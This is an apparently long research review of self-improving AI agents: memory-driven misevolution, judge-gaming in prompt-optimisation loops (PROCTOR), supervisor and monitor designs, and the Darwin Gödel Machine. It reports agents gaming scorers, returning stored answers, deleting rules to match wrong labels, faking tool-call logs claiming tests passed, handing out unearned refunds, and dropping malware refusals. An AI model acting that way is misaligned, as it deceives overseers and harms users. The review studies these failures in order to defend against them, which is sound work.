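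The effect of a rule also depends on its type and on the agent that reads it. In a trial of an agent that helps people reflect, *Faithful Where It Can Be Checked* (2026) found that the agent obeyed only rules that someone could check from its output, such as a limit of two sentences per reply. It did not follow rules about its manner, such as not being overly agreeable. *Markdown Is Not a Firewall* (2026) reports a test of one rules file on four coding agents. One agent lost a third of its score on hidden tests, while the other three agents' scores changed by less than 2.5 points. An operator who switches to a new model may therefore get different behaviour from the same playbook.

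### Human-written and machine-written rules

The evidence so far suggests that whether machine-written rules work better depends heavily on how the machine writes them. If they worked better however they were written, operators might accept them without reading them.

Gloaguen, Mündler-Sasahara and colleagues (2026), in *Evaluating AGENTS.md*, compared instruction files on 138 programming tasks from 12 software projects. Files written by the projects' developers beat machine-written ones by a statistically significant 7% on average. Neither kind did significantly better than no file, and both raised costs. *Do Context Files Help Coding Agents?* (2026) also found no benefit and attributes the failures to a lack of programming skill, which no instruction file supplies. But Gloaguen and colleagues also found that agents generally followed the instructions, so a file that doesn't raise the score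 can still be useful for control, for instance by making an agent follow a project's unusual conventions.

Skills have shown larger effects. In *SkillsBench*, Li, Liu and colleagues (2026) gave agents expert-written skills for 87 tasks in fields from cybersecurity to finance. The average pass rate across 18 combinations of model and software rose from 33.9% to 50.5%. With three of those combinations, they also had agents write their own skills before starting. These agents' pass rates were 8.1 to 11.5 points lower than with no skills. Some never opened what they had written, some spent so much effort writing that they had too little left for the task, and some followed their own confident but wrong advice. Short, focused skills also helped far more than exhaustive documentation, which added only 0.7 points. A long playbook may come to resemble that documentation.

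This comparison puts machine-written skills at a disadvantage, however. As *SkillGenBench* (2026) points out, the agents wrote each skill after receiving the task and used it immediately. They had no earlier attempts to learn from, whereas ACE builds its playbook from scored attempts.

Machine-written rules do better with feedback. In *When Rules Learn* (Tao, Hu and colleagues, 2026), an agent invented, tested and discarded rules for rewording searches of Chinese court cases. With the largest model, searches reworded with its rules found an average of 61.55% of the relevant cases, against 60.52% for three human-written rules. With the smallest model, they found 60.29%, slightly below the human-written rules.

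*Skill∞* (Tao, Wu and colleagues, 2026) reports the clearest win for machine-written rules. Its system tries out skills, revises them based on automatic scores, and also improves its own revision procedure. On 83 SkillsBench tasks it reached 60.7%, compared with 56.4% for human-written skills, 45.5% for no skills and 42.9% for skills that an agent wrote without feedback. Results varied widely by field. The machine-written skills won by 92.0% to 40.0% in mathematics, which had only five tasks, but human-written ones won by 68.6% to 51.4% in cybersecurity and by 37.8% to 26.7% in finance. The system also tuned a separate skill for each task, while SkillsBench required its human contributors to write for a whole class of problems.

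The method works only where a program can score the results reliably, which was also the difference between ACE's successes and its failure on FiNER. Despite their results, Tao and colleagues recommend reviewing what the skills do, and when agents load them, before using them. Optimised skills can contain executable scripts, and an agent may activate a skill without asking its user.

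## Good scores, bad lessons: the misevolution experiments

A reliable score can show that an agent is getting better at its task, but not what else it is learning. Shao, Ren and colleagues (2025), in *Your Agent May Misevolve*, tested whether agents become less safe as they learn from their own results. They use the word "misevolution" for self-improvement that leads to harmful or undesirable behaviour nobody intended. They studied four routes:

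- **Model.** The agent trains on tasks it sets itself, which changes its weights. After such training, a small coding model refused 0.6% of requests for malicious code, down from 31.3%, although the training tasks contained nothing harmful.
- **Tools.** The agent writes small programs and reuses them later. Across eight models, an average of 65.5% of the test cases ended unsafely. One agent had written a tool that makes two folders identical, then chose it to update a single settings file on a live system, which would have deleted all the other settings.
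- **Workflow.** A program rearranges the steps in which models work on a task. After 20 rounds of optimising for coding accuracy, refusals of malicious requests fell from 36.3% to 5.6%. The new workflow generated three answers and picked one, and in an example with a harmful request it picked the most complete malware.
- **Memory.** The agent stores records or lessons from past tasks and reads them before new ones. This route is closest to a written rule set because the model stays the same and text steers it.

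### A coding agent that stopped refusing

The main coding test used SE-Agent, which solves software problems and stores strategies drawn from its attempts. Shao and colleagues ran it with Qwen3-Coder-480B, a large open model, for three rounds on 50 problems from SWE-bench Verified, a collection of real software bugs. They then gave the model 160 requests for malicious code, such as ransomware, with and without the stored strategies.

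Without the strategies, the model refused 159 of the 160 requests (99.4%) and fulfilled 1 (0.6%). With them, it refused 87 (54.4%) and fulfilled 33 (20.6%), and its other 40 responses were neither refusals nor full successes. Meanwhile, the share of software problems the agent solved rose from 46% to 60%.

Shao and colleagues suspect that agents rely on past experience without reflecting on it. The test can't confirm this because the prompt that contained the strategies also told the model to learn from earlier successes and use them to complete the current task. That instruction alone might make refusals less likely. A run with the same instruction but scrambled strategies, like the memory-tampering experiments of Zhao, Wang and colleagues, would separate the effect of the instruction from that of the strategies. If the instruction is the cause, deleting individual strategies won't help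 an operator.

### How a refund becomes a habit

To test more ordinary decisions, Shao and colleagues prepared 40 cases, ten each in customer service, sales, medicine and finance. Each case gave the agent a stored history of actions and user ratings, followed by a new request. An answer counted as unsafe if the history led the agent to an inappropriate decision, such as one that harmed the user or the business.

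In one service case, a customer asks what the exchange policy is. The agent's prompt defines an interaction as successful if the customer's satisfaction score is at least 90 out of 100. According to the agent's memory, refunds have succeeded 99.5% of the time, with an average score of 98, while explaining the policy has succeeded 2% of the time, with an average score of 15.

The memory also contains six past conversations. In the three successes, the agent gave a refund. One of these customers had only asked about the return policy, but rated the conversation 99 and commented, "I... didn't even ask for a refund, but okay, thanks!" In the three failures, the agent explained something or offered a discount. In one of these, which scored 20, a customer complained of being charged twice, and the agent explained that the second charge was a temporary hold that would disappear within days.

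When asked about exchanges, Gemini 2.5 Pro refunded the customer's most recent order without explaining the policy. It justified this by citing the 99.5% success rate and the earlier refund that nobody had requested, and called a refund "the only logical path".

The habit develops in a few steps:

1. A customer receives a refund and gives a high rating, whether or not the refund was due.
2. The memory stores the action and the rating, but not what the refund cost or whether the customer was entitled to it.
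3. Another customer asks a question. The agent looks for the action with the best record, which is a refund.
4. This customer is pleased too, so the record of refunds improves further, and the agent explains the policy even less often.

The test case ends at the third step, and the fourth is what would presumably follow in a live loop.

Every record in such a memory could be accurate. No entry is an instruction to refund everyone, so a manager searching the memory for bad rules wouldn't find one. Each lesson in ACE's playbook is at least written as a sentence that someone can object to, but here the manager has to infer the lesson from the ratings. The clearest warning is the comment from the customer who hadn't asked for a refund, and that conversation is recorded as a success. A deterministic check may be more useful here than reading the memory. If the shop's software paid refunds only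 on orders with an open complaint, the agent could still learn the habit but couldn't refund other orders.

### Results by model

Shao and colleagues tested seven models. The table shows how many answers an LLM judge considered unsafe in one of three runs. Human judges disagreed with the LLM judge on at most two answers per model.

| Model | Service | Sales | Medicine | Finance | Total of 40 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
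| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 10 | 10 | 10 | 9 | 39 |
| GPT-4.1 | 8 | 10 | 10 | 4 | 32 |
| Qwen3-235B | 10 | 10 | 6 | 4 | 30 |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 9 | 10 | 6 | 4 | 29 |
| GPT-4o | 8 | 9 | 6 | 1 | 24 |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 10 | 7 | 6 | 0 | 23 |
| GPT-5 | 8 | 0 | 6 | 0 | 14 |

Shao and colleagues write that top models, including GPT-5 and Claude Sonnet 4, acted against the interests of users or businesses in more than 60% of cases. The seven models combined did so in 68% of cases in this run, but GPT-5 did so in only 35% and Claude Sonnet 4 in 58%.

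Customer service had the worst results, with 63 unsafe answers out of 70, compared with 22 in finance. Shao and colleagues suggest that high stakes activate a model's safety training. This explanation fits finance, where Claude Sonnet 4 refused to advise a user who wanted to steal from a grandparent's retirement account. It fits medicine less well, where 50 of 70 answers were unsafe. Gemini 2.5 Pro told a user who had been shot in the chest to rest and breathe deeply, because sending people to the emergency room had received poor ratings. The customer service result matters most for a shop, since models seem most likely to give unsafe answers to routine requests.

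With an empty memory, no model gave an unsafe answer. The prompt still defined success as a score of 90 or more, so the target alone did not cause the unsafe answers. But this test compares a very one-sided history with no history at all, so it doesn't show what a more balanced history would do.

### Can the history arise by itself?

Shao and colleagues wrote the histories for the 40 cases by hand, so these results show that models will follow a skewed record, but don't show how often a working loop would produce one. They also ran a simulated service desk for 100 rounds, starting the agent with an empty memory. Qwen2.5-72B played both the customer and the agent. An automated evaluator rated each reply, and the ratings went into the agent's memory. Every ten rounds, they tested the agent on ten queries.

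The agent's safety was stable until round 60, when it collapsed. According to the logs, the agent had granted an unreasonable refund between rounds 50 and 60 and received a high rating for it. If that one refund was the cause, an operator watching for a gradual decline would have had no warning, and would have needed to spot one bad entry among about sixty.

This is only one run, and it's unclear which instructions its evaluator used. Those printed in the appendix describe a customer who asks a drone salesperson for something impossible and gives a high score only if the salesperson lies. They may belong to another test, since this run involved a service desk. If this run did use them, its ratings rewarded dishonesty by design, and the result is weak evidence about ordinary customers.

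### Newer models

The seven models in the 40 cases date from 2025 or earlier. The follow-up studies did not rerun these cases on 2026 models, but two of them tested related failures. *SEABench* (Das, Viswanathan and colleagues, 2026) comes closest. It gave a simulated personal assistant access to a fictional user's emails, calendar, finances and health records. During the early tasks, the assistant received feedback on its performance and could change its instructions, memory procedures or tools. The researchers then stopped further changes and tested it on later tasks, using Kimi K2.5, Grok 4.3 and GPT 5.6 Luna.

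Assistants that had changed themselves completed more tasks than unchanged copies (47.2% against 35.7%), but they also failed 316 of 720 safety tests, while the unchanged copies failed none. That zero is largely due to the method, in which a program repeatedly rewrote the test tasks to find ones that only the changed assistant failed. Across all the versions the program tried, the changed assistants failed 1,105 of 3,435 times (32%) and the unchanged ones 833 times (24%). This increase is still clear but much smaller, and the search may have inflated it too.

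When the assistant could edit its instructions, failures often came from a new rule that contained words like "always" or "all future" and overrode the original safety instructions. ACE's lesson about roommates had similar wording.

Mao, Zhao and colleagues (2026), in *Practice Makes Unsafe*, examined what agents learn from malicious tasks. They used four agent programs, including Claude Code and Codex, all running on the model MiniMax-M2.7. In their opening example, a user asks the agent to write a script that sends a project's private settings to an outside address, and to save this as the standard set-up. Much later, someone asks only for the standard set-up for a new copy of the project, and the agent also installs the script that sends out the private settings.

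All 21 combinations of agent and learning method wrote unsafe skills, and 15 caused harm in a new session that contained only benign tasks. When Mao and colleagues replaced the malicious tasks with benign ones, the average rate of harm in the new session fell from 13.1% to 1.5%. This suggests that ordinary experience doesn't usually make agents dangerous. But in two combinations that they studied more closely, the rate averaged 16.0% without any malicious tasks. *On Safety Risks in Experience-Driven Self-Evolving Agents* (2026) also reports, from experiments with Qwen3 models and DeepSeek-V3.2, that benign tasks alone can make agents less safe.

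Newer models therefore still have the problem, but its size depends heavily on what the agent experiences. A shop can't count on that experience being benign, since some customers will try to talk the agent into refunds they aren't owed.

### Adding a warning

Most of Shao and colleagues' remedies add a sentence or two to a prompt. For memory, they told the agent to use its memories only for reference and to decide independently.

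| Route and measure | Before learning | After learning | With remedy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Memory: malicious requests refused | 99.4% | 54.4% | 66.9% |
| Memory: unsafe answers in the 40 cases | 0% | 71.8% | 51.4% |
| Workflow: malicious requests refused | 36.3% | 5.6% | 13.1% |
| Model: safe answers after extra safety training | 64.0% | 59.5% | 62.75% |

None of these remedies restored the original level of safety. The memory warning is still worth including because it has almost no downside, and the coding agent solved 60% of its software problems with or without it. For tools, the researchers asked agents to assess outside code before adopting it. Qwen3-235B then rejected 69.0% of projects with hidden malicious code, up from 7.3%, but still accepted almost a third.

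Another weakness of the workflow remedy, which Shao and colleagues acknowledge, is that someone has to find the faulty step before adding a warning to it. They also recommend, but did not test, logging every self-modification, running safety tests before changes go live, keeping a tested rollback mechanism, and requiring human review of changes to the agent's basic goals.

### Adding a second model

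A stronger option is to have another model check what the agent learns. In Mao and colleagues' system, SafeEvolve, a critic looks for unsafe passages in each new skill, and an editor can delete or narrow them but cannot add text. This reduced harm in new sessions from 21.3% to 4.0%. It also reduced the share of legitimate tasks the agent completed from 53.3% to 40.7%, because some repairs removed steps the agent needed. A second version tests repairs on benign tasks before accepting them, which raised completion to 52.0%, with harm at 5.3%.

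Das and colleagues instead monitored the agent's written reasoning. Their monitor caught 56 of 79 harmful outputs (71%) and wrongly flagged 11 of 113 safe ones. When the agent had changed its tools, the monitor caught only 54.8% of the harmful outputs, because the agent's reasoning can look harmless even when the tool's code is faulty.

*ANCHOR* (Shi, Wang and colleagues, 2026) adds an external LLM supervisor to the learning process. It covers the model route, using two systems, AZR and R-Zero, in which a model sets itself problems, solves them and trains on the results. The supervisor reviews the problem, the plan, the reasoning and the answer, and reports how many answers passed an automatic check. It can point out errors and risks but doesn't provide solutions. Another model call combines its comments into a summary, which is added to the prompt for the next training step.

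Shi and colleagues tested the trained models on Shao and colleagues' cases with skewed histories. The table shows the percentage of cases in which each model resisted the bad lesson. The fixed prompt contained similar safety advice but no feedback from a supervisor.

| Starting model | Before training | Self-training | With fixed prompt | With ANCHOR |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-Coder-3B | 53.7 | 58.5 | 56.1 | 58.5 |
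| Qwen2.5-7B | 56.1 | 36.6 | 41.5 | 46.3 |
| Qwen2.5-Coder-7B | 58.5 | 53.7 | 58.5 | 61.0 |
| Qwen2.5-Coder-14B | 73.2 | 65.9 | 68.3 | 70.7 |
| Qwen3-4B | 56.1 | 29.3 | 39.0 | 53.7 |
| Qwen3-8B | 61.0 | 34.1 | 43.9 | 73.2 |

ANCHOR beat the fixed prompt every time, and on Qwen3-8B it more than doubled the resistance left after ordinary self-training. However, three of the six models still ended up with lower scores than they started with. The test was also small, apparently 41 cases, since every score is a multiple of 1/41. For three of the models, ANCHOR beat the fixed prompt by a single case.

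The supervisor was also unusually well prepared for this test. Its published instructions tell it to look for "unnecessary freebies" given to satisfy historical preferences, and use a refund as an example of how to phrase feedback. It might do worse on a failure that nobody has described to it. The most valuable part of its feedback was the record of which answers had passed the automatic check. Removing this record lowered performance across all five measures, including coding and mathematics, by an average of 14.3%, more than twice the effect of removing any other part. Much of the benefit may therefore come from a fixed test rather than the supervisor's opinions.

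ANCHOR does little by itself to restore human control. Training uses the supervisor's feedback immediately, without waiting for a person to approve changes. In effect, the design adds a second automated judge, which can also make mistakes. ANCHOR does log each of the supervisor's comments with the time, the stage of the task and the supervisor's decision, such as to continue or retry. An operator could read the log, notice a bad lesson, and stop the training or rewrite the supervisor's instructions, but the training loop doesn't require anyone to read it.

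## When the judge was wrong: the PROCTOR field report

*LLM-as-a-Judge Is Not an Oracle* (Wahi, 2026) reports what happened in production when automated judges made mistakes. Over several months, Wahi, an AI research engineer, ran loops in which one model rewrote another model's prompt and a program kept whichever version scored best. The agents reviewed commercial contracts, checked documents against compliance policies and assessed code. The scoring failed in eleven ways. PROCTOR, the resulting design, takes the final decision on a change away from the LLM judge.

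### Ten test suites and four kinds of failure

Two of the ten test suites cover contract work, with 100 cases of redlining (marking up a contract with proposed edits) and 47 of contract analysis. Each case has a written statement of what a good answer must contain, and an LLM judge decides whether the agent's answer satisfies it. Seven smaller suites, with 9 to 19 cases each, cover compliance questions such as whether a document uses its defined terms consistently. Each of these cases gets separate scores for whether the agent recognised a violation, whether it quoted the right passage, and whether its explanation matched a human reviewer's, which is the only score that needs an LLM judge.

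In the tenth suite, a judge rates 54 code directories from 1 to 5 on qualities such as readability and robustness. The loop rewrites the judge's prompt to bring its ratings closer to reference ratings. Senior engineers rated 15 of the directories, and a model tuned to agree with them rated the other 39. Wahi concedes that this is the arrangement the report argues against, but the alternative was no benchmark.

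The eleven failures fall into four classes, according to where the scoring broke down:

| Class | What was wrong | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Judge bias | The LLM judge's opinion | The judge gave 4 out of 5 to a code library that contained login credentials, and described code that silently discards errors as defensive |
| Scoring software | The programs and formulas around the judge | An agent returned correct findings as a list, and the scoring program crashed |
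| Reference answers | The labels that define a correct answer | One test case required the agent to report a full stop as a fatal violation |
| Reward hacking | What the loop did with such weaknesses | A rewritten prompt imitated the judge's preferred vocabulary |

### Four failures in detail

The strangest failure happened in an early version of the loop for code ratings, when the rewriting model replaced the judge's entire scoring rubric with a placeholder. Without a rubric, the judge wrote prose that contained none of the ratings the scoring program expected. The program's fallback for unreadable output was to record a 3 for every quality. On a five-point scale, a constant 3 is never off by more than two points, and it was closer to the human ratings than the original judge's 4s and 5s. The average error fell from 0.96 to 0.92, so the loop promoted the emptied prompt. Only a human audit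 caught the problem. Every program had worked as its developers intended, but nobody had considered that the fallback ratings would count toward the score.

In the compliance work, a program reversed correct answers from human reviewers. It turned the reviewers' records into labels by looking for a particular string. If the string was missing, it labelled the clause as compliant, even where the reviewer's comment described a violation. One agreement lacked tax clauses that its jurisdiction required. A reviewer had assessed it correctly, but the program marked it as compliant. When the agent reported the missing clauses, the judge relied on the label and counted a false alarm. The optimizer, the model that rewrites the prompt, then deleted the tax rules to make the agent's output match the label, which raised the score but made the agent worse at its job.

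A third loop exploited a weakness in the judge that compares explanations. This judge gave a lot of weight to certain standard terms, and the optimizer changed the agent's prompt so that every explanation began with a stock preamble full of them. The share of explanations that passed rose from 23.1% to 80.0%, but the agent identified defects no more precisely than before. If both figures come from a single compliance suite, they aren't strictly comparable because they are based on different numbers of cases. With at most 19 cases, 23.1% can only be 3 out of 13, and no whole number out of 13 gives 80.0%.

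Finally, some perfect scores were false. In early runs on six suites, agents scored 100% by returning stored copies of the expected answers instead of doing the work. The test case about the full stop revealed this, because no honest analysis of the contract would produce the answer it required. After Wahi removed access to the stored answers, agents scored 68.1% (32 cases) on the 47-case contract suite and between 35.3% and 88.9% on the other five.

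### Why a loop follows its judge's errors

In a one-off evaluation, mistakes like these produce a wrong number, which someone may later correct. In a loop, they decide which prompt survives. In a follow-up paper, *Optimizing the Score, Losing Sight of the Task* (2026), Wahi defines the gap between the score and the real quality of the work as:

g = Ĵ − J

Ĵ is the agent's average score and J is the average quality the operator wants, so g is the amount by which the judge overrates the agent. A change to the prompt therefore changes the score by ΔJ + Δg, and this sum is the only signal the loop receives. The stock preamble raised g and left J roughly unchanged. Deleting the tax rules lowered J but raised g by more. Both changes raised the score, as a real improvement would.

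Some errors are harmless in this respect. A judge that scores every prompt one point too high still ranks them correctly, because g is the same for all of them. The dangerous errors depend on something the optimizer can change, such as vocabulary. They can also be easy to exploit, since adding a preamble takes one edit, while finding more real violations requires better legal rules.

Wahi also works through a small example with five possible answers and no language model. One of the answers is poor, with a true value of 0.10, and comes up only once in 200 attempts, but a faulty scorer gives it a perfect 1.00. A single attempt has an average true value of 0.31. Picking the highest-scoring of eight attempts raises this to 0.68, because the scorer is roughly right about the common answers. Picking from thousands lowers it to 0.10, because the overrated answer is almost certain to be among them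 and has the highest score.

This is an instance of Goodhart's law, which *Large Language Models Hack Rewards, and Society* (2026) summarises as saying that a measure stops being good once it becomes a target. It also means an operator can't judge a scorer's safety by its accuracy on ordinary answers. A check of 50 ordinary answers would most likely miss the answer that comes up once in 200.

### Six attempts to improve the judge

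The obvious remedy is a better judge, and Wahi spent six rounds trying to build one for the code ratings. The results were as follows, with percentages converted to numbers of directories:

| Round | Change to the judge's prompt | Exact matches (of 54) | Average error |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Original rubric | 25 | 0.67 |
| 2 | Stricter definitions to counter leniency | 24 | 0.69 |
| 3 | Limits on the score for memory leaks in server code | 25 | 0.69 |
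| 4 | Step-by-step verification | 24 | 0.65 |
| 5 | Limits on the score for similar leaks in interface code | 23 | 0.72 |
| 6 | Reasons first, then the score | 28 | 0.57 |

Only the last change, in round 6, helped. It made the judge give its reasons before its score and left the rubric's wording alone. Until then, the judge had given its score first. A language model writes its output in order, so the reasons could only justify a score that was already fixed. Wahi concludes that a judge can ignore a rubric's advice but has to follow a fixed output order.

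The numbers behind this are small. Round 6 gained five directories over round 5 but only three over the original rubric. Repeating an unchanged test typically moved a result by up to one case, so rounds 2 to 5 may be no better or worse than the original rubric.

The final prompt had also scored much better during tuning, when it matched the human ratings on 12 of the 15 directories in a subset (80%). If those are the 15 that the engineers rated, it matched the labels on only 16 of the other 39. Wahi attributes the drop to overfitting, but a model labeled those 39, which might explain part of the drop.

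Even the best version of the judge disagreed with the reference ratings on almost half of the directories. A loop that has to rely on such a judge needs some other protection against its errors.

### Separate roles and a fixed order of authority

Wahi keeps the LLM judge in PROCTOR but makes it an advisor. The design divides the work among four roles:

- The **Critic** reads the failed cases and explains what went wrong, but may not suggest wording.
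- The **Optimizer** turns that diagnosis into a small patch to the prompt. It can't test or apply the patch.
- The **Teacher**, another LLM, grades the text of the patch, for instance on whether the new rule would apply beyond the cases that prompted it. It can reject a patch but can't write one.
- The **Orchestrator** runs the tests, applies patches and keeps the records. It is the only role with tools.

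The Critic, Optimizer and Teacher start each iteration with no memory of earlier ones and receive only what the Orchestrator passes them. In the shop's loop, this would mean that a model proposing a looser refund rule couldn't also put it into force.

For a current prompt S and a proposed patch p, the Orchestrator applies the patch only if

M(p) ∧ T(p) = 1

and keeps it only if

R(S ⊕ p) ≥ R(S)

M(p) is 1 if the patch passes every deterministic check, and T(p) is 1 if the Teacher approves it. The symbol ∧ means "and", so a 0 from either one blocks the patch. S ⊕ p is the patched prompt, and R is the share of training cases that the agent passes. If R falls after the patch, the Optimizer can try up to three repairs, and then the Orchestrator restores the last good prompt.

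A patch is rejected if it fails any of four deterministic checks, regardless of the Teacher's assessment. It may add no more than one example and make no more than two edits, or five if the Critic has called for a restructuring. It may not tell the agent to read files, search or run commands. The patched prompt must still be readable by the software and ask for the same output format.

The order also saves money, because the checks cost practically nothing and the tests are expensive. On one run with the hundred-case suite, the tests used about 45 million tokens, while the Critic, Optimizer and Teacher together used about 15,000.

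PROCTOR also sets aside a frozen set of test cases before the loop starts. The models that diagnose, write and grade patches are never given these cases, and the Orchestrator receives only the overall pass rate. If the pass rate rises on the training cases but not on the frozen ones, PROCTOR records a warning. In the hundred-case suite, the rate rose by 11.1 points on 81 training cases and by 10.5 points on 19 frozen ones. Wahi treats this as good evidence of general improvement, but the rise on the frozen cases amounts to only two more passes. The seven compliance suites have no frozen cases because PROCTOR sets none aside for suites with fewer than 20 cases.

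Wahi turned the case about the full stop into a deliberate technique, and now plants "canaries", cases that no honest agent can pass, so that a perfect score triggers an investigation before anyone trusts the result. The follow-up paper adds that a passed canary is a warning, not proof of cheating, because a badly written case or an unrelated bug could also produce a pass. Wahi also advises keeping canaries out of the ordinary quality score, where they would reward the wrong answer.

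The weakest part of the acceptance rule is R, because it depends on the same judges and labels that caused the trouble. A patch that adds a stock preamble needs only one edit, leaves the output format alone and raises R. Deleting the tax rules would also raise R while the label was wrong. The Teacher might object to either patch, but it is an LLM reading text that another LLM wrote to satisfy it. Re-testing misses both patches because neither lowers the score.

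R is also noisy on small suites. In a suite of nine cases, a patch that breaks one case can survive if another happens to pass on the re-test. Ren's finding that noisy evaluations can't reliably identify real improvements suggests this is a serious weakness.

### What the thirteen rejections amount to

PROCTOR's records list 13 rejections or reversals over about fifty iterations. In six of these, the patch passed the deterministic checks and the Teacher approved it, but the agent then did worse on the re-test. One suite's pass rate fell from 88.9% to 33.3%, which would be a drop from eight cases to three in the nine-case suite. Three other patches told the agent to read files or run commands, and two added too many examples. The remaining two entries are the emptied rubric and a canary that an agent had passed.

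Not every case in the total clearly shows PROCTOR stopping a bad patch. The two patches with too many examples may have followed their instructions, because the models' shared guidelines allowed three examples while the check allowed one. The emptied rubric shouldn't count as a success, since Wahi reports elsewhere that the loop had promoted it and only a person caught it. The canary exposed a dishonest test run rather than a bad patch. That leaves nine patches that PROCTOR clearly stopped or reversed, six of them only after they had taken effect in the test environment.

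Those six are the best argument for re-testing, because the Teacher grades a patch's wording, which doesn't show how the agent will behave under it. But the list leaves out patches the Teacher rejected, so it can't show how useful the Teacher was overall.

The report has other limits, most of which Wahi acknowledges. All the models came from one family, most suites had fewer than 20 cases, and each pass rate came from a single run. The systems run on internal infrastructure, so the code isn't public and nobody else can reproduce the numbers. Wahi also didn't run a controlled comparison of the same tasks with and without the safeguards. The report is good evidence that these failures happen, but it can't show how common they are or how many of them PROCTOR prevents.

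### Where people remain, and what they could miss

Software normally does all four jobs in PROCTOR's correction step. LLM judges and programs evaluate the results, the Optimizer writes the change, the acceptance rule approves it, and the Orchestrator undoes it if the score falls. Outside this step, people supply most of the reference answers, write the deterministic checks and the canaries, and can audit the prompt and a scorecard of every iteration.

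These jobs are important, and the emptied rubric shows what an audit can do. But an auditor who looks mainly at the scorecard would see the stock preamble as a jump from 23.1% to 80.0% and the loss of the tax rules as an improvement. An auditor who reads the prompt itself would notice the preamble, but would notice the missing tax rules only by comparing the prompt with an earlier version or by knowing that it should include them.

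Biddulph and Carroll (2026), in *Prompt Optimization Makes Reward Hacking Legible*, give some reason to hope that reading prompts can reveal cheating. They ran GEPA, the prompt-search method from OpenAI's recipe, on three tasks with a loophole in the scoring. In one, a model had to build a chain of words and list every possible flaw in its own answer. The grader read the whole response, so the model could score higher by not admitting flaws. Across the three tasks, prompts that led to frequent cheating usually described the trick in plain language. When another model removed those passages, cheating fell and the real quality of the work rose.

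The conditions were favourable, though, because most of the experiments explicitly asked the optimizer to look for such tricks, and the model that cleaned up the prompts knew which trick to remove. A person reading PROCTOR's prompts wouldn't know in advance what to look for. Biddulph and Carroll also found that a prompt might not mention a bad habit the model already has, and that a few prompts caused cheating through indirect wording.

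The position of a rule matters as well. Four of Wahi's test cases timed out because the prompt told the agent to read a file it had no tools to open. An exception placed below that instruction fixed two of them. A more forceful version at the top of the section fixed all four. An auditor who found the first exception in the prompt could easily have assumed it worked.

Some decisions also depend on where a rule came from. A limit on the length of contracts might come from a professional standard, or the Optimizer might have inferred it from three failed cases. The wording could be the same in both cases, but only the professional standard provides a good reason for the rule. PROCTOR leaves this question to the Teacher, although an experienced contract reviewer would be better placed to answer it. The reviewer would also have time to read every patch before it takes effect, since there are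 only about fifty iterations over several months, with a few edits in each.

### Judges that fall behind their agents

PROCTOR's judges can also go out of date as the agents improve. In *J-Zero* (2026), a system in which models train one another, a fixed judge's scores eventually stopped separating good answers from bad ones. To address this, several studies from October 2026 tried revising the judge along with the agent.

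Chen, Yan and colleagues (2026), in *When the Critic Falls Behind*, built a system that keeps a rubric of an agent's current weaknesses and uses it to decide what to change in the agent's prompts, tools and memory. They tested it in five fields, including software engineering and mathematics. The unmodified agent averaged 44.2% on new tasks. After modification, the agent averaged 53.7% with a rubric that changed along with it, 45.8% with no rubric, and 44.4% with the original rubric kept fixed. Chen and colleagues explain that an outdated rubric keeps directing changes at problems the agent no longer has.

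In that system, only the diagnosis changes. The definition of success stays fixed, and results on a separate set of tasks determine whether an update is accepted. *DUET* (Gao, Pal and colleagues, 2026) goes further by letting a program rewrite the prompt of the LLM judge that supplies the scores. The program revises the judge in one round and the agent in the next, so that any change in the results can be traced to one revision.

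On a set of finance questions, the agent's score rose from 92.8% to 96.5%, and the judge's agreement with the benchmark's own evaluator about which of two answers was better rose from 67.9% to 75.0%. On customer-service tasks, the agent's score rose from 80.3% to 89.4%, but the judge's agreement barely changed, from 88.7% to 89.3%.

In one comparison, the program took the finance tasks in a fixed order instead of choosing the most informative ones. The agent still reached 95.9%, but the judge's agreement ended at 62.7%, below where it had started. An agent can therefore improve while its judge gets worse, and an operator who checks only the agent's results wouldn't notice.

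A safer arrangement is to keep the judge fixed during each run and revise it only between runs. Li, Yuksel and colleagues (2026) did this in *VeriEvolve*, using judge programs that a model wrote for 30 tasks involving files and folders. Guided by these programs, a weaker agent went from solving 6 tasks to solving 18. The programs had passed 21 of its results, but a separate verifier that the loop never had access to showed that three of those passes were wrong. After revision, the programs rejected all three.

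Without that verifier, Li and colleagues would have needed another way to find the mistakes. They point out that earlier systems with changing judges also relied on something outside the loop, such as trusted reference answers or human judgment. *Keep or Roll Back?* (2026) applies the same idea to an improvement loop for robots. A judge whose data and settings are hidden from the improving system tests each update and decides whether to keep it.

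For the shop, the outside reference could be a set of conversations that a manager grades personally and keeps away from the loop. The manager would have to add new ones as the agent changes, because older conversations may not contain its new mistakes. Gao and colleagues compared their judge only with the benchmarks' own evaluators, because human evaluation on that scale would have cost too much.

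## What change records revealed: the Darwin Gödel Machine

A trusted set of test cases can show an operator that a judge's scores are wrong, but not which change to the agent made them wrong. Finding that out takes a record of the changes. Zhang, Hu and colleagues (2025), in *Darwin Gödel Machine*, kept such a record for a coding agent that edits its own code, and it exposed a version that had cheated its way to a perfect score. (They are a different group from the developers of ACE.)

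The Darwin Gödel Machine (DGM) is named after the Gödel machine, a theoretical program that rewrites its own code only when it can prove the rewrite will help. Such proofs are impossible in practice for most changes, so the DGM tests each rewrite on a benchmark instead.

### An agent and its archive

The first agent is a language model with two tools, one for running commands and one for viewing and editing files. The model itself never changes. The agent edits the code around it, which includes its tools, its prompts and the order in which it works. Each round has four steps:

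1. A program picks a parent from an archive of earlier versions. It favours versions with high scores and few offspring, but every version keeps some chance of selection.
2. A model reads the logs of the parent's benchmark attempts and proposes one improvement.
3. The parent writes that improvement into its own code, which creates a new version.
4. The new version attempts ten coding tasks, and more if it does well. If it runs and can still edit code, it joins the archive, even if it scored lower than its parent.

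No person judges or approves versions during a run. The archive keeps weaker versions because they sometimes lead to better ones. In the main run, performance dipped twice along the line that led to the best agent. The archive also lets people trace any version back through its ancestors.

In these 2025 results, the first agent solved 20.0% of the SWE-bench problems it attempted, and the best later version solved 50.0%. On Polyglot, a set of tasks in several programming languages, the share rose from 14.2% to 30.7%. The experiments used Claude 3.5 Sonnet and o3-mini, which are far weaker than current models.

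### The missing markers

Zhang and colleagues also used the DGM to try to fix a fault in the agent. When its input got very long, Claude 3.5 Sonnet sometimes wrote out a tool call and its result as ordinary text without using the tool. In one example, its output stated that six tests had passed, although it had run none. *The Darwin Gödel Machine*, an article by Sakana AI, which co-developed the system, reports that the agent later read this kind of false log and treated it as evidence that its code had passed.

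To detect the fault, the researchers had the agent's code add special markers to its record whenever the agent actually used a tool. A checking program searched the model's own text for these markers, which would show that the model was imitating a tool call. Each version attempted three tasks and could score up to 2 points, one for making no false tool claims and one for using tools in every model call.

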